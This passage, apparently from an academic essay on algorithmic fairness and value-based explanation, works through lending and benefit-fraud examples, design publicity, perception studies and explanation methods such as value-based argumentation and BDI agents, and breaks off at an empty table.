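A good payer in group A is four times as likely to be turned away as a good payer in group B. This gap follows from the other numbers, even if nobody at the lender did anything to favour B.

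To see why, let D be the number of people in a group who would default and G the number who would repay. Let c be the share of defaulters the system catches and r the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted. The system refuses c × D defaulters. They make up a share r of all refusals, so for each of them there are (1 − r)/r wrongful refusals. Dividing the wrongful refusals by the number of good payers gives

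share of good payers refused = c × (1 − r)/r × D/G

This is 0.8 × 0.25 × 50/50 = 0.20 for group A and 0.8 × 0.25 × 20/80 = 0.05 for group B. If c and r are the same for both groups, the shares can be equal only if D/G is also the same, the system never refuses a good payer, or it catches no defaulters.

Alexandra Chouldechova published this identity in a 2017 paper on software that predicts reoffending. The identity explained much of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use. The news organisation ProPublica had found that among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, about 45% of black defendants but only 23% of white defendants had been labelled higher risk. The tool's developer replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims could be true because the two groups had different recorded reoffending rates. Petersen notes that the tool didn't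 use race as an input, but that other inputs, such as income and housing, led it to predict reoffending more often for black defendants.

Whether the lender's system is fair depends on the conception of fairness. On one conception, a lender is fair if a refusal is equally good evidence of default whoever receives it. The system is fair in this sense because r, which measures the strength of that evidence, is 80% in both groups. On another conception, a lender is fair if people who would repay run the same risk of refusal whichever group they belong to. The system is unfair in this sense because that risk, shown in the last row of the table, differs between the groups.

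The lender could change the system to satisfy the second conception, but either way of doing so would harm some applicants. It could refuse 12 more good payers in group B, which would raise the share of good payers it refused there to 20%. Then only half of the people it refused in B would have defaulted, and nobody in A would be better off. Or it could lower the share of good payers it refused in A to 5%. If it kept r at 80%, it could then refuse only 10 of A's 50 defaulters, and 40 people in that group would get loans they couldn't repay, up from 10. A lender that set out to protect people from debt would be failing the group that most needed protection. A more accurate model would reduce the conflict, but only a perfect one would remove it.

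David Chalmers has proposed testing whether a dispute is verbal by banning the disputed word and seeing whether any disagreement is left. If the lender and its critics stop saying "fair", they can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about whom to refuse. Their dispute is therefore not just about a word, so it is more than the ambiguity that worried Gallie's critic. The ban still helps, because neither side can then accuse the other of getting the figures wrong.

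The identity shows that no imperfect system can meet both measures when the groups differ in this way. It doesn't show that fairness requires both measures, or even one of them, so it leaves open whether the dispute can be settled. The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that fairness requires neither. He imagined people assigned to two rooms, each holding a coin with a known bias. An algorithm that predicts each toss from the coin's bias alone treats everyone alike, yet both measures can differ between the rooms if the coins do. Critics can reply that groups of borrowers aren't like rooms full of coins, because past injustice may be why more people in one group default. That disagreement is about what fairness is for, and either side could be wrong.

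The lender never finds out which of the people it refused would have repaid, so it has to estimate the wrongful refusals, and the estimate may be poor.

### The same numbers in a clinic and a benefits office

Suppose the table describes a test for a disease. Group A has 50 sick people and group B has 20, and the system sends everyone it flags for a quick scan. It flags 80% of the sick people in each group, along with ten healthy people in A and four in B who don't need the scan. Most people would probably say that the equality that matters here is giving sick people in both groups the same chance of having their illness caught, which the system does.

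Now suppose the system looks for benefit fraud, and the agency stops people's payments while it investigates. One in five honest claimants in group A loses their rent money, compared with one in 20 in group B. The system is equally good at catching cheats in both groups, but that doesn't help the honest people who lose their money. Fairness here seems to require that honest claimants in both groups face a similar risk of losing their payments. If the agency can't achieve that, it should at least keep paying people until it has proof.

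Lending is somewhere in between. A wrongful refusal is worse than an unnecessary scan but usually less urgent than a missed rent payment, and a wrongful approval can hurt the borrower as well as the lender. The value in each case is fairness, and the numbers are the same, but being flagged has different consequences, so the mistakes that most need to be shared equally also differ.

A measure that suits one purpose can also fail at another. Huang and Grote mention systems that used a school's past results to predict a student's grade. Past results might be a reasonable guide to which schools need more help, but they are a poor measure of what an exceptional student at a weak school deserves.

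Context can also change a value's weight. A patient may tell a doctor about their drug use because the doctor needs to know, but rightly object if a lender asks about it. Privacy means much the same thing in both places but carries less weight in the clinic. Some software represents this with numerical weights that vary by context. Tzeng and Dignum point out that weights also change over time, for instance when growing concern about the environment leads people to put sustainability ahead of other aims. They also describe how a single value can support both sides of an argument. One person defends a polluting factory because the jobs are good for the community, and another opposes it because the pollution is bad for the community, so giving the community's good more weight wouldn't settle their disagreement.

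It is harder to say when a value's meaning has changed. In 1890, the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis defended privacy as a right to be let alone, with intrusive newspapers and cameras in mind. Today many people would call it an invasion of privacy if a lender inferred from someone's shopping that they were pregnant, even if the lender never entered their home or published anything. Either "privacy" has acquired a new meaning, or people have discovered what the old one implied, much as Dworkin's parent discovers what fairness requires. In both cases, a lender's system that met its designers' understanding of privacy ten years ago may not meet applicants' understanding of it now, even if nobody has changed the software.

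Context can change what fairness or privacy requires without making either relative to people's opinions. The right dose of a medicine depends on the patient's weight, not the doctor's opinion, and a doctor can get it wrong. Similarly, what fairness requires of a benefits agency may depend on what happens to the people it flags, but not on who is judging. Relativism and context-dependence differ when people judge the same situation differently. If the agency thinks its system is fair and the claimants think it isn't, a relativist says each is right by their own standards, while someone who accepts only context-dependence can say the agency is wrong.

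### Deciding while people disagree

Lenders have to process applications while the definition of fairness is still disputed. The quickest solution is to stipulate a definition, such as "by 'fair' we mean that a refusal is equally good evidence of default in every group". Petersen notes that specifying a value at least helps people know where to look when checking whether a system complies with it. But a good payer from group A who hears that the system is fair in the lender's sense still runs four times the risk, and may reasonably feel that the lender has answered a different question. The lender can also pick whichever definition it already meets. Bowker (2026), in *When I say essentially contested concept*, adds that imposing a single correct definition on such a concept impoverishes it. That seems right if the definition is meant to settle the dispute over fairness, but not if the lender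 is only reporting what it tested.

Another approach limits the reasons that a decision maker may rely on. According to the idea of public reason, which owes most to Rawls, people who exercise power over others should justify their rules by principles that all reasonable citizens could accept. Decision makers and the people they decide about often disagree about values, and in 2018 Binns applied public reason to algorithms to find a standard that didn't simply favour whoever was in charge. Under this standard, a public lender couldn't refuse loans because its director's religion condemns debt, since citizens of other faiths could reasonably reject that reason. But the standard still allows principles that conflict. Reasonable citizens can accept both that a refusal should be equally good evidence for everyone and that good payers should run equal risks, and the lender in the example can't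 follow both principles.

It is also unclear how far the standard extends to private firms. Huang and Grote invoke public reason when they discuss public institutions. They say that people might want to know, among other things, whether the model of a company that filters job applicants performs similarly across demographic groups. In the loan example, the answer to that question depends on which row of the table one reads.

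Perhaps the people involved should decide what can't be settled by principles. Yurrita and colleagues argue that audits rely too much on machine-learning specialists, who can miss problems that appear only when people use a system. They want a wider range of people to discuss where values conflict and negotiate the criteria, and they match the way information is presented to the needs of each kind of participant. This could work well for choosing between the two conceptions of fairness, because applicants know better than engineers what harm a wrongful refusal does.

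The most serious problem is who takes part. The 10 good payers whom the lender refused in group A have the strongest complaint, but they can't be invited because nobody knows which of the 50 refused applicants they are. People who will apply next year are absent too. Those who do attend may agree on something that suits them at the others' expense. If they don't agree, someone needs a rule for combining their views. Tzeng and Dignum say that how to combine them is a normative question, so the participants may disagree about the rule as well.

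The remaining option is to adopt a definition for now and let people challenge it. Gallie would approve, since he thought that people who recognise a concept as essentially contested will treat rival uses as a permanent source of useful criticism, which should improve the quality of argument. He also saw a risk that people who learn they can never persuade their opponents will stop arguing and use force. In a bank or a benefits office, the more likely danger is that staff will say fairness means different things to different people and carry on as before.

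The main objection to this option is that the lender's definition decides who gets a loan until someone successfully challenges it. People who have just been refused a loan rarely have the time or money to dispute a definition, and they may not know that they have grounds to. A single refusal looks the same under either conception, and only figures for whole groups show that good payers in group A run four times the risk. Huang and Grote say that it is up to the applicant to find an error in a single decision, but up to developers and decision-making authorities to show that a model is reliable. It would make sense to treat fairness like reliability. The lender would then have to publish the figures for both measures, including the one on which it does badly, and explain why it prefers the other. A regulator or a consumer group could then dispute that choice.

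## Explaining a whole system by the values it was built to serve

A consumer group can dispute a lender's fairness measure only if it knows how the lender turned fairness into a number. Explanations of single decisions don't show this, and they can mislead. Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020), in *Transparency as design publicity*, describe a loan applicant who learns that the decision would have been different if the applicant had been of another race. This looks like discrimination even if the designers used race to make the system's error rates more equal across groups. And if a lender discriminates through postcodes, a counterfactual explanation may not mention race. To tell these cases apart, people need an explanation of the whole system, including what its designers wanted it to achieve and how well it does so.

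### From a value to a number

Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, describes a three-level hierarchy with values at the top, norms below them, and design requirements at the bottom. Norms spell out what a value requires in a particular setting, and design requirements are specific enough for an engineer to build. One can also read the hierarchy upwards by asking what each requirement is for, which helps when nobody wrote the values down at the time. To judge a finished system, one also needs a fourth level, the measured result.

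For a lender, the chain might look like this (the figures are invented).

| Level | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Protecting people from debts they can't repay | How much risk is too much |
| Norm | Don't lend to people who can't afford the repayments | Refused people who then borrow elsewhere on worse terms |
| Design requirement | Refuse if repayments would exceed 30% of recorded income | Rent, children and undeclared earnings |
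| Measured result | 3% of borrowers missed three payments within a year | Borrowers who paid on time with money from relatives |

Before designers write any norm, they choose what a value means, and a lot can depend on that choice. Van de Poel's example is a health app that has to respect privacy. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little as possible and delete it after a while. If privacy means control, the app can collect more, but users must be able to decide who sees what and change their minds. If privacy means that information should go only where people find it fitting, such as to their doctor but not their employer, somebody has to settle those norms in advance and build them in. An app could therefore meet every requirement for secrecy and still give its users no control. Choosing between such conceptions is "conceptualisation", which is largely independent of the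 setting. Working out what the chosen conception requires of this particular app is "specification".

Designers also lose meaning when they replace what they want to measure with a stand-in that a computer can record. Casacuberta, Guersenzvaig and Moyano-Fernández (2022), in *Justificatory explanations in machine learning*, give the example of software that supposedly predicts crime. Its data cover only crimes that the police solved and a court tried. If the police make more arrests in some neighbourhoods than in others, the software will partly predict where they make arrests.

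A sensible requirement can undermine the value it was meant to serve. Buijsman cites a simulation in which two groups had to receive loans at equal rates. The poorer group received more loans it couldn't afford and defaulted more, so the financial gap between the groups grew.

Finally, a good test result may not carry over to real use. Software that works on data from hospitals in Brazil might do worse in Japan. Staff may also ignore it, as operators did in a pilot of software that was supposed to detect cardiac arrest during emergency calls.

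### Design publicity

Loi and colleagues want deployers to publish the whole chain. They call this design publicity, and it has four parts:

- **Value transparency:** what the system is for, whom this benefits, and which other values limit how it pursues that goal.
- **Translation transparency:** how the designers turned these goals into something measurable, and why they did it that way.
- **Performance transparency:** how well the system achieves the goals, and how and on what data someone tested this.
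- **Consistency transparency:** proof that the deployer applies the same rules to everyone.

They illustrate translation with an airline that wants to predict "churn", meaning which customers it will lose, to estimate future profits. The airline could count customers as lost if they bring in no revenue for a year, or only if they also don't fly. Someone who took two trips on free promotional tickets is lost under the first definition but not under the second. A model trained with the first definition would learn to treat people who fly free as lost. Neither definition is simply wrong, so the airline should publish the one it used and its reasons.

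In a longer example, a stadium uses face recognition to keep out terrorists. The company that sells the system declares that admitting a terrorist is exactly as bad as turning away an innocent fan. It therefore trains the system to maximise accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct. To see why the public should know this, suppose that one of 50,000 people at the gates is a terrorist. A system that lets everybody in makes one mistake and is 99.998% accurate. A system that stops the terrorist and ten innocent fans makes ten mistakes, so it scores lower, at 99.98%. Loi and colleagues expect security experts to object that missing a terrorist is far worse. They want deployers to invite such objections, but don't require a perfect justification from the start.

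Consistency depends on how people use a system, not on its design. Loi and colleagues imagine a hospital that allocates scarce life-saving treatment at random, until the head physician's son needs it and the person in charge skips the draw. If the system is a black box, outsiders can't check for this by reading the rules, but Loi and colleagues say it is technically feasible to prove that a deployer followed its rules without revealing them. They also want deployers to announce when they retrain a model, because the same person might then get a different answer.

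They therefore conclude that if a system's goals are justified, it achieves them well enough, and the deployer applies it consistently, then all its decisions are just, including the mistaken ones. The idea comes from Rawls, who held that people's shares of goods are just if they result from just institutions. A refused applicant who would have repaid the loan can't demand an exception, because the system would no longer achieve its goals if everyone who wanted an exception got one.

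This is a good reply to the physician's son, but it is less convincing for an applicant who defaulted because of a hospital stay. The lender could make the same exception for everyone in that position and still be consistent, so the applicant can accept the whole argument and reply that the lender needs a better rule.

### What the developers meant

Translation transparency mainly covers definitions that end up in the code. Casacuberta and colleagues want developers to also document the ideas behind those definitions, in a short statement they call a justificatory explanation. In it, the team describes how it understands the project's key concepts, how this understanding shaped its decisions, and why it thinks those decisions are justified.

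Their example is an app that tracks snoring to warn people about health risks. On the philosopher Christopher Boorse's theory, being healthy means having a body that functions normally for one's age and sex. A team that accepts this will compare users' snoring, weight and pauses in breathing with statistical norms. On another theory, health is a person's real ability to do the basic things that a dignified life involves. A team that accepts this might care more about whether users have decent housing and can get healthy food, and might doubt that snoring is the right thing to track. It would also need more data, much of it sensitive and some of it hard to quantify. Users who are told only that "this app improves your health" would not learn about any of these differences.

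Such a document only has to show readers what guided the team, whether or not they agree with it. Sometimes that will be enough to stop the project. Suppose a team says its cameras will make public spaces safer by detecting criminal intentions from the way people walk. Without looking at any code, a reviewer can ask what theory connects someone's walk to their intentions.

Casacuberta and colleagues accept that a team may come up with its reasons afterwards, since designers often work by intuition and a later argument can test that intuition. Their argument defends the document as a justification but not as an explanation, so dating each entry would help.

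### A register of precautions

Some governments publish information about whole systems in online registers. In 2024, Buijsman examined an entry in Amsterdam's register for software that estimates the risk that someone is illegally renting a home to holidaymakers. The city describes many precautions. It researched how complex the model could be without fitting its training data too closely. It uses SHAP so employees can see what a risk score is based on, and it planned to check for bias with a standard toolkit during the pilot. Employees get training and written instructions so they don't trust the software too much.

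The entry gives no results for any of this. Buijsman points out that its description of the model's performance would fit a system that is right 60% of the time as well as one that is right 99% of the time. The toolkit offers several measures of fairness that can conflict, and the city doesn't say which one it cares about. Readers have to trust that the developers saw acceptable results. A pilot may not have many results to report yet, and Buijsman grants that the city disclosed far more than most organisations do. But good intentions are weak evidence of how a machine-learning system behaves, because its behaviour is hard to predict from the steps its developers took.

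Buijsman is more sympathetic to design publicity, and to model cards, which are standard forms for reporting a model's intended use, data and test scores. His complaint is that both concentrate on the software. They leave out the staff who act on its output and the procedure for challenging it, although people care about being heard as well as about the result. Loi and colleagues could add these things without changing their theory, and Buijsman presents his own proposal as an extension of such approaches. He asks for five items:

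1. The values that matter for the whole decision-making process, including the people in it.
2. The conception of each value.
3. Measurable requirements based on each conception.
4. The results, including how stable they are over time.
5. Any conflicts between the values, and the choices made about them.

### The five items for a fraud detection system

A benefits agency might fill in the items as follows. The conceptions of fairness and contestability are close to ones Buijsman suggests, and **all the figures are invented**. The agency pays benefits to 102,000 people, of whom 2,000 are committing fraud. Of the 100,000 honest claimants, 20,000 are immigrants. Software flags suspicious claims, and a caseworker decides whether to accuse the claimant. Independent investigators recheck random samples of all claims to estimate the true numbers.

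| Item | Value: preventing fraud | Value: fairness | Value: contestability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conception | Only people who are entitled to benefits get them | Wrongful accusations fall equally on immigrants and others | Wrongly accused people can clear their names quickly and without losing money |
| Requirement | Accuse at least 40% of those committing fraud | The shares of honest people flagged, and accused, differ by at most 0.1 percentage points | Withdraw at least 90% of the wrongful accusations that people contest within four weeks, and keep paying them meanwhile |
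| Result this year | 900 of 2,000 (45%) | Flagged: 200 immigrants (1%) and 800 others (1%). Accused: 140 immigrants (0.7%) and 320 others (0.4%) | 207 of 230 (90%), all paid meanwhile |
| Result last year | 46% | Flagged: 1% and 1%. Accused: 0.6% and 0.4% | 91%, all paid meanwhile |

The fifth item concerns the conflict between catching fraud and leaving honest people alone. At present, the software flags 1,000 people who are committing fraud and 1,000 who aren't. With a lower cut-off, it would flag 1,400 who are and 3,600 who aren't. The agency kept the higher cut-off, so it misses 400 more cases of fraud but spares 2,600 more honest people an investigation, or 6.5 people for each case missed. The agency says it did so because investigations frighten people away from benefits they need, and most of the extra fraud involves small sums.

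People can argue with this. A taxpayer might think 6.5 is too many, and a claimant too few. They can also see that the software treats honest immigrants and other honest claimants alike but the caseworkers don't. Caseworkers cleared 60% of the honest non-immigrants the software had flagged, but only 30% of the honest immigrants. If the agency had reported only on its software, it would have passed its own fairness test. If it had listed only precautions, it might have written that caseworkers receive training in equal treatment.

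The agency could also look for a way to avoid the conflict instead of choosing a trade-off. Van de Poel calls this innovation. For instance, the agency could write to everyone the software flags and let them correct honest mistakes before anyone investigates. If this worked, it could lower the cut-off with less harm to honest people.

### Starting from the tensions

Buijsman's format relies on the agency to notice which of its values conflict. Yurrita and colleagues instead arrange values for algorithmic systems in a circle, like Schwartz's, with conflicting values opposite each other. A team that strengthens one value can look across the circle to see which others it may be weakening.

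They break each value down into criteria, and each criterion into signs that a system meets it. These can be numbers, working practices or cues that users can see. For contestability, the agency might count successful appeals, have a routine for reviewing them, and put a visible "dispute this" button on its website. A team can use the framework as a checklist for a finished system or as a guide while designing one. A companion website by Yurrita and colleagues sorts ways of presenting this information by audience: developers, auditors, experts in the field the data come from, and decision subjects.

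The circle makes conflicts harder to overlook, but surveys support Schwartz's version, whereas Yurrita and colleagues drew theirs from documents on AI ethics and reviews of them. Conflicts also vary between systems. The benefits agency can't check whether it treats immigrants fairly unless it records who is an immigrant, so claimants lose some privacy. The conflict would be much smaller for an agency that already needs this information to work out who is entitled to benefits.

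### How people judge such information

In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) studied whether such explanations make people think better of a system. An algorithm divided snacks and drinks within 23 groups, 71 people in all, who kept what they received. (This study is separate from Lee's food donation project.) Participants told the algorithm how much they wanted each item, saw who got what, and rated the fairness of the result. They rated it again after the researchers explained the algorithm's fairness rules and showed a table of everyone's preferences and results. Finally, participants could try out other divisions, discuss them and change the result before rating it a third time.

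In interviews, participants said that the explanation of the rules didn't by itself make them trust the algorithm or see its results as fair. The researchers didn't collect ratings between the explanation and the table, so there are no separate figures for the explanation. The table had mixed effects. Some people were relieved to learn that others had wanted the items they got, but 30 mentioned uneven shares as unfair. Eight found that the algorithm's idea of fairness differed from their own, which is useful for an explanation to reveal even though it lowers the ratings.

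Control over the outcome improved perceived fairness across the board, although only 22% of the groups changed anything. Many participants tried to find a better division and couldn't. Others liked hearing why somebody wanted an item. Because control always came last and included a conversation, the experiment can't show how much each of these contributed. Dividing snacks also matters far less than losing benefits, and claimants have no such control over who gets accused of fraud.

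In *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*, Martin and Waldman (2022) tested whether people see decisions made on bad grounds as less legitimate. They ran nine online surveys of 384 to 538 people each in the United States. Each person read 20 to 30 short descriptions of decisions by companies, such as whom to hire or which insurance claims to pay, and rated each decision's legitimacy from −100 to +100. Ratings were 40 to 47 points lower when a decision was partly based on race than when it was based on a person's online activity. Even using the day of the week, which is arbitrary but not offensive, lowered ratings by 23 to 35 points.

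Procedures made much less difference. The right to appeal added at most about 8 points compared with a plain notice that a computer had made the decision, and had no clear effect in two of the four surveys that tested it. Telling people that the company had carried out an impact assessment worked no better than the notice. This fits Buijsman's complaint about lists of precautions, since participants learned that an assessment was done but not what it found.

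More recent evidence is thin and mixed. *Disentangling fairness perceptions in algorithmic decision making* (2023) reports that explanations made people feel better informed and that the chance to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer, but it found no evidence that human oversight helped. In *Legit or Not?*, a student thesis with 164 participants, Sanchez Velez (2025) found that Dutch citizens consider automated decisions by local government less legitimate without human oversight.

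None of these experiments gave people a set of values with the results for each, so they don't test Buijsman's proposal directly. Higher ratings also wouldn't prove that a system deserved them. In the study by Lee and colleagues, 12 people who saw the table blamed any unfairness on the participants for entering the wrong preferences, a reaction a deployer might welcome whether or not its algorithm was good.

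### When the deployer sets its own test

All of these proposals leave many choices to the people whose system is being examined. The fraud agency chose its values, its conceptions of them and the results that would count as success. It also reported the more favorable of two correct percentages for contestability. Its 90% counts only the people who appealed. Half of the 460 people it wrongly accused never appealed, and only 207 of the 460, or 45%, cleared their names in time.

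Loi and colleagues can reply that the agency's choices are at least open to challenge. Here they are, because the agency published the numbers of people along with the percentages, so anyone can divide 207 by 460. If it had published only "90%", it would still have disclosed a value, a measure and a result, but nobody outside the agency could have found the problem. So deployers should publish counts as well as scores.

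Omissions are harder to challenge. Buijsman expects journalists and auditors to notice when a list omits an important value, and some values come from outside sources such as European guidelines. A reader could easily see that the agency didn't mention privacy, but couldn't tell how much privacy claimants had lost, because the agency has no figures on it. Few readers would think to ask about single parents, whom the agency never compared with anyone else.

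Involving more people in the choice would help with this. Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy*, an account of a workshop with Van de Poel, discusses inviting all the interest groups, which takes a lot of work, or letting a small group choose and record its decisions. One participant suggested an online document that more and more people could add to. Van de Poel warns that negotiation can produce designs that suit the most powerful parties but are morally unacceptable. Claimants who fear the agency may not feel free to criticise it directly.

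A regulator could reduce the problem without a large consultation by choosing some of the groups and measures itself. It could also make the agency commit to its requirements before it sees the results. Otherwise, an agency that catches 45% of fraud can decide afterwards that its target was 40%.

Even if an independent test were done and the agency met every requirement in its table, claimants could still object to having software score them for fraud at all. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) criticises much of the research on fair machine learning for proposing statistical criteria without asking whether anyone should have the power in question. The agency could add the law that permits the scoring to its five items, but claimants would learn from it only where the power comes from. The public and its representatives should decide whether the agency should have that power,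 ideally before anyone builds the system.

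## Explaining a single decision by values

An applicant can read everything a lender publishes about its system and still not know why their application failed. If the lender lists both protection from debt and access to credit as values, the applicant needs to know which one took priority in their case, and why. Several methods try to provide this explanation, most by writing the values into the software that makes the decision.

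### Arguments and audiences

Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2009), in *Abstract Argumentation and Values*, imagine two colleagues travelling to a conference in Paris. Trevor wants to fly because it is quicker, and Katie wants to take the train because it is more pleasant. Neither can refute the other, since both arguments are sound. Which argument persuades the listener depends on how much they care about speed and comfort.

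Value-based argumentation turns this into a procedure. It needs a set of arguments, a list of which ones attack which, the value each promotes, and a ranking of the values, called an "audience". For a given audience, argument A defeats argument B if A attacks B and the audience doesn't rank B's value above A's. For the refused loan, the arguments might be these.

| Argument | Value it promotes | Attacks |
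|---|---|---|
| a: Refuse, to protect the applicant from debt | Protection | b |
| b: Grant, to widen access to credit | Access | a |
| c: The defaults came from an illness, and the applicant has repaid them | Accuracy | a |

Arguments a and b attack each other because the lender can't both refuse and grant the loan. Argument c attacks a because it casts doubt on the reason for worrying about this applicant.

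Suppose the lender ranks protection above accuracy, and accuracy above access.

1. The attack by c on a fails, because the lender ranks protection above accuracy.
2. The attack by b on a fails, because the lender ranks protection above access.
3. The attack by a on b succeeds.
4. Nothing defeats a or c, so both stand, and b falls.

The lender could then write: "We accept that an illness caused your defaults and that you have repaid them. We are still refusing, because our first priority is protecting people from debt." This is unusually candid for a refusal letter, since the lender concedes the applicant's point.

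Now suppose the lender ranks accuracy above protection, and protection above access.

1. The attack by c on a succeeds.
2. Nothing attacks c, so c stands and a falls.
3. The attack by a on b would succeed, because the lender ranks protection above access. But a has already fallen.
4. Nothing else attacks b, so b stands.

This letter might read, "We normally refuse someone with two recent defaults. Yours came from an illness and you have repaid them, so this reason for refusal doesn't apply to you, and we are granting the loan."

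The three values can be ranked in six ways, and the lender refuses the loan only under the two rankings that put protection first. Under the other four it grants the loan, though not always for the same reason. If it ranks access first, then protection, then accuracy, b defeats a directly and the illness makes no difference. So an applicant who gets the loan can't work out the lender's ranking from that alone. Wyner and colleagues find similarly that two agents can accept the same proposition with different numerical weights.

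But argument c causes a problem if it only reports facts. Bench-Capon and Atkinson give factual arguments a special value, Truth, which every audience must rank first, because preferring to travel by train doesn't make the trains run during a strike. A purely factual c would therefore defeat a for every lender, and every lender should grant the loan. A lender can rank protection above c only if c also contains a judgement, such as that defaults caused by illness shouldn't count against people. It would be better to split c into its facts and its judgement. The applicant could prove the facts with hospital records and bank statements, and the lender could then defend its view of the judgement.

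Bench-Capon and Atkinson also spell out what an argument for an action contains. In certain circumstances, the action brings about a new situation, which achieves a goal, which promotes a value. An applicant could dispute any of these steps, for example by replying that a smaller loan would protect them just as well. The discussion website Parmenides uses this structure to ask the public which part of a government's argument they reject. A lender that asked applicants the same question could find out whether they mostly dispute its facts or its values.

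The method has two serious weaknesses. It ranks values without measuring how much of each is at stake, so a lender that puts protection first will let a tiny gain in protection outweigh an enormous gain in access. Also, anyone who knows a decision can usually find a ranking that produces it. Bench-Capon and Atkinson describe a reconstruction of an 1805 case in New York, in which Post was hunting a fox when Pierson killed it and carried it off. The court found for Pierson. In the reconstruction, it did so because it put the clarity of the law above the values that favoured Post, such as encouraging a hunt that helped farmers. That may be right, but a ranking explains a decision only if the decision maker actually used it.

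### A robot that scores its duties

*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) addresses both weaknesses. Its example is a robot that helps an elderly person at home. The robot scores each possible action on seven duties, from 2 for satisfying a duty well to −2 for violating it badly. Suppose the robot has reminded a patient to take their medicine, the patient has refused, and the robot's battery is full. These are the scores for four of its six actions, on the four duties where at least one of these actions has a nonzero score.

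| Action | Staying ready | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the patient that it will notify an overseer | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer now | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Charge the battery | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Go back to waiting for tasks | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot compares actions in pairs, using a principle with ten clauses. Under one clause, it prefers an action that is at least 1 point better at avoiding harm, as long as the action is no worse at preventing long spells of immobility, at most 1 point worse at keeping commitments and at most 2 points worse at doing good. Warning is 2 points better than charging at avoiding harm and meets the other conditions, so the robot prefers it. Warning is also a point worse on both readiness and autonomy, which the clause allows. The two actions score the same on doing good, so that value plays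 no part in the explanation. Notifying the overseer scores the same as warning except that it is a point worse for the patient's autonomy, so the robot warns first.

To produce the clauses, ethicists judged pairs of actions in cases where they agreed about which was better, and a program searched for conditions that fit all of their judgements. Liao and colleagues think this is better than ranking values, because values probably don't form a complete ranking and one action can satisfy some duties and violate others to different degrees. For a lender, such a principle could let a large gain in access outweigh a small loss of protection, but not the reverse.

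The robot's explanation uses the same scores and clauses that determined its action. Liao and colleagues prove that their argument-based version accepts exactly the actions the robot could choose, so nobody has to infer a ranking from the robot's behaviour. Their system can also reason about conflicting facts. If one sensor reports a full battery and another a low one, and the system has information that the battery is faulty, it rejects the "full" reading and recalculates the scores. A loan applicant whose file contains somebody else's default would similarly want the lender to reject that record and reassess the application.

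But the explanation goes no further than the clause. A patient who asks why avoiding harm should outweigh their autonomy would need to hear about the cases the ethicists judged, though Liao and colleagues leave the link between cases and clauses to later work. The patient may also disagree with the ethicists. Someone who refuses their pills because of side effects might think a warning violates their autonomy by more than one point.

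### Preferring one option to another

In *Why Bad Coffee?*, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues have software explain itself in terms of its beliefs, goals and valuings, meaning the particular actions or outcomes it favours. The paper builds on *No Pizza for You*, in which Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues describe agents that take a user's value priorities into account when they choose a plan.

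In the example, an agent can get coffee from three places. The kitchen has bad coffee and requires a staff card, a colleague called Ann has good coffee but must be in her office, and a shop has very good but expensive coffee and requires money. To explain a trip to the shop, the software reports the condition that made the shop possible ("I had money"), the conditions that ruled out other options ("Ann was not in her office"), and the agent's preference for the shop over the remaining options. If coffee quality matters most to the agent, the software adds that the shop's coffee is the best. It can also mention the agent's goal, a step the agent took to prepare for a later one, or an attempt that failed.

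Explaining a decision by values would be useful for loans because the explanation covers the options that were not chosen. If a lender's software refused an application when it could have offered a smaller loan, it would have to report either that something ruled out the smaller loan or that it ranked refusal above it.

People seem to like such explanations. In a survey by Winikoff and colleagues, 109 people ranked five explanations of the same trip for coffee. They preferred the one that combined a valuing with beliefs and the one that compared the options in detail ("This coffee is better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop"). The bare statement "This is the best possible coffee available" came last in two of the three groups. People would probably respond just as poorly to a lender that wrote only "we value responsible lending".

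Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, used a different example, in which a phone assistant buys a bus ticket for someone who usually walks or cycles home. Including a valuing multiplied the odds that people would prefer an explanation by about 11, compared with 2.27 for beliefs and 1.72 for goals. The favourite explanation contained valuings and beliefs but no goals. It wasn't the shortest, so people don't simply prefer the shortest explanation.

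These surveys measured which explanations people prefer, not whether the explanations were true. Worryingly, the results suggest that people would also like an explanation based on valuings the deployer had invented. In the bus example, though, the valuing also gives the user something to correct. The assistant explains that the bus is quickest and that it believes speed matters most to the user. Someone who walks for the exercise can see at once that this belief is wrong.

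### Contesting a decision with Algocate

In Hénin and Le Métayer's Algocate, a user challenges a decision, and the system tries to justify the decision by citing a norm that is independent of the model and giving evidence that the norm applies to the case. If it can't, the decision may need changing.

Suppose the loan applicant objects that the lender shouldn't count defaults they have since repaid. The lender might have a rule that two defaults within a year justify a refusal, whatever happened afterwards. Algocate could then cite the rule and the dates. If the rule instead covers only unpaid defaults, the applicant has a good case, even though the model gave them a risk of 0.8.

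Unlike the robot's method, this one doesn't require the model to contain values, so a lender could use it with an ordinary predictor of default. But it gives a justification rather than an explanation, since the model may have produced the score without using anything like the rule. Values enter only through the norms, and if the lender writes the norms, an applicant still can't dispute them. When two norms conflict, such as one on over-indebtedness and one on equal access, the system needs a way to rank them, which is the problem Bench-Capon's audiences address.

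### Leaving things out

None of these methods determines how much an explanation should include. In *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience*, Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024) propose Exanna, a framework in which agents choose what to reveal based on their own values and their listener's. The weight given to each value can depend on the context. In one example, an agent gives health a weight of 0.6 and privacy 0.4 during a pandemic, and the reverse in normal times.

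The simulation that tested Exanna was simpler. It was set entirely in a pandemic, where 200 agents moved between homes, offices, parties, a park and a hospital and decided whether to wear a mask. Half valued only health and half valued only freedom. When one agent met another, it gave reasons for its choice. The other agent added any new information to its beliefs, worked out what it would have done in the same position, and accepted the reasons if it would have made the same choice.

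Tzeng and colleagues compared three societies of agents. In one, agents shared everything they knew about their situation. In another, they shared the rules behind their decision. In the third, Exanna agents also shared their rules but left out private facts unrelated to either side's values. Each society ran ten times for 30,000 steps.

| | Share everything | Share rules | Exanna |
|---|---|---|---|
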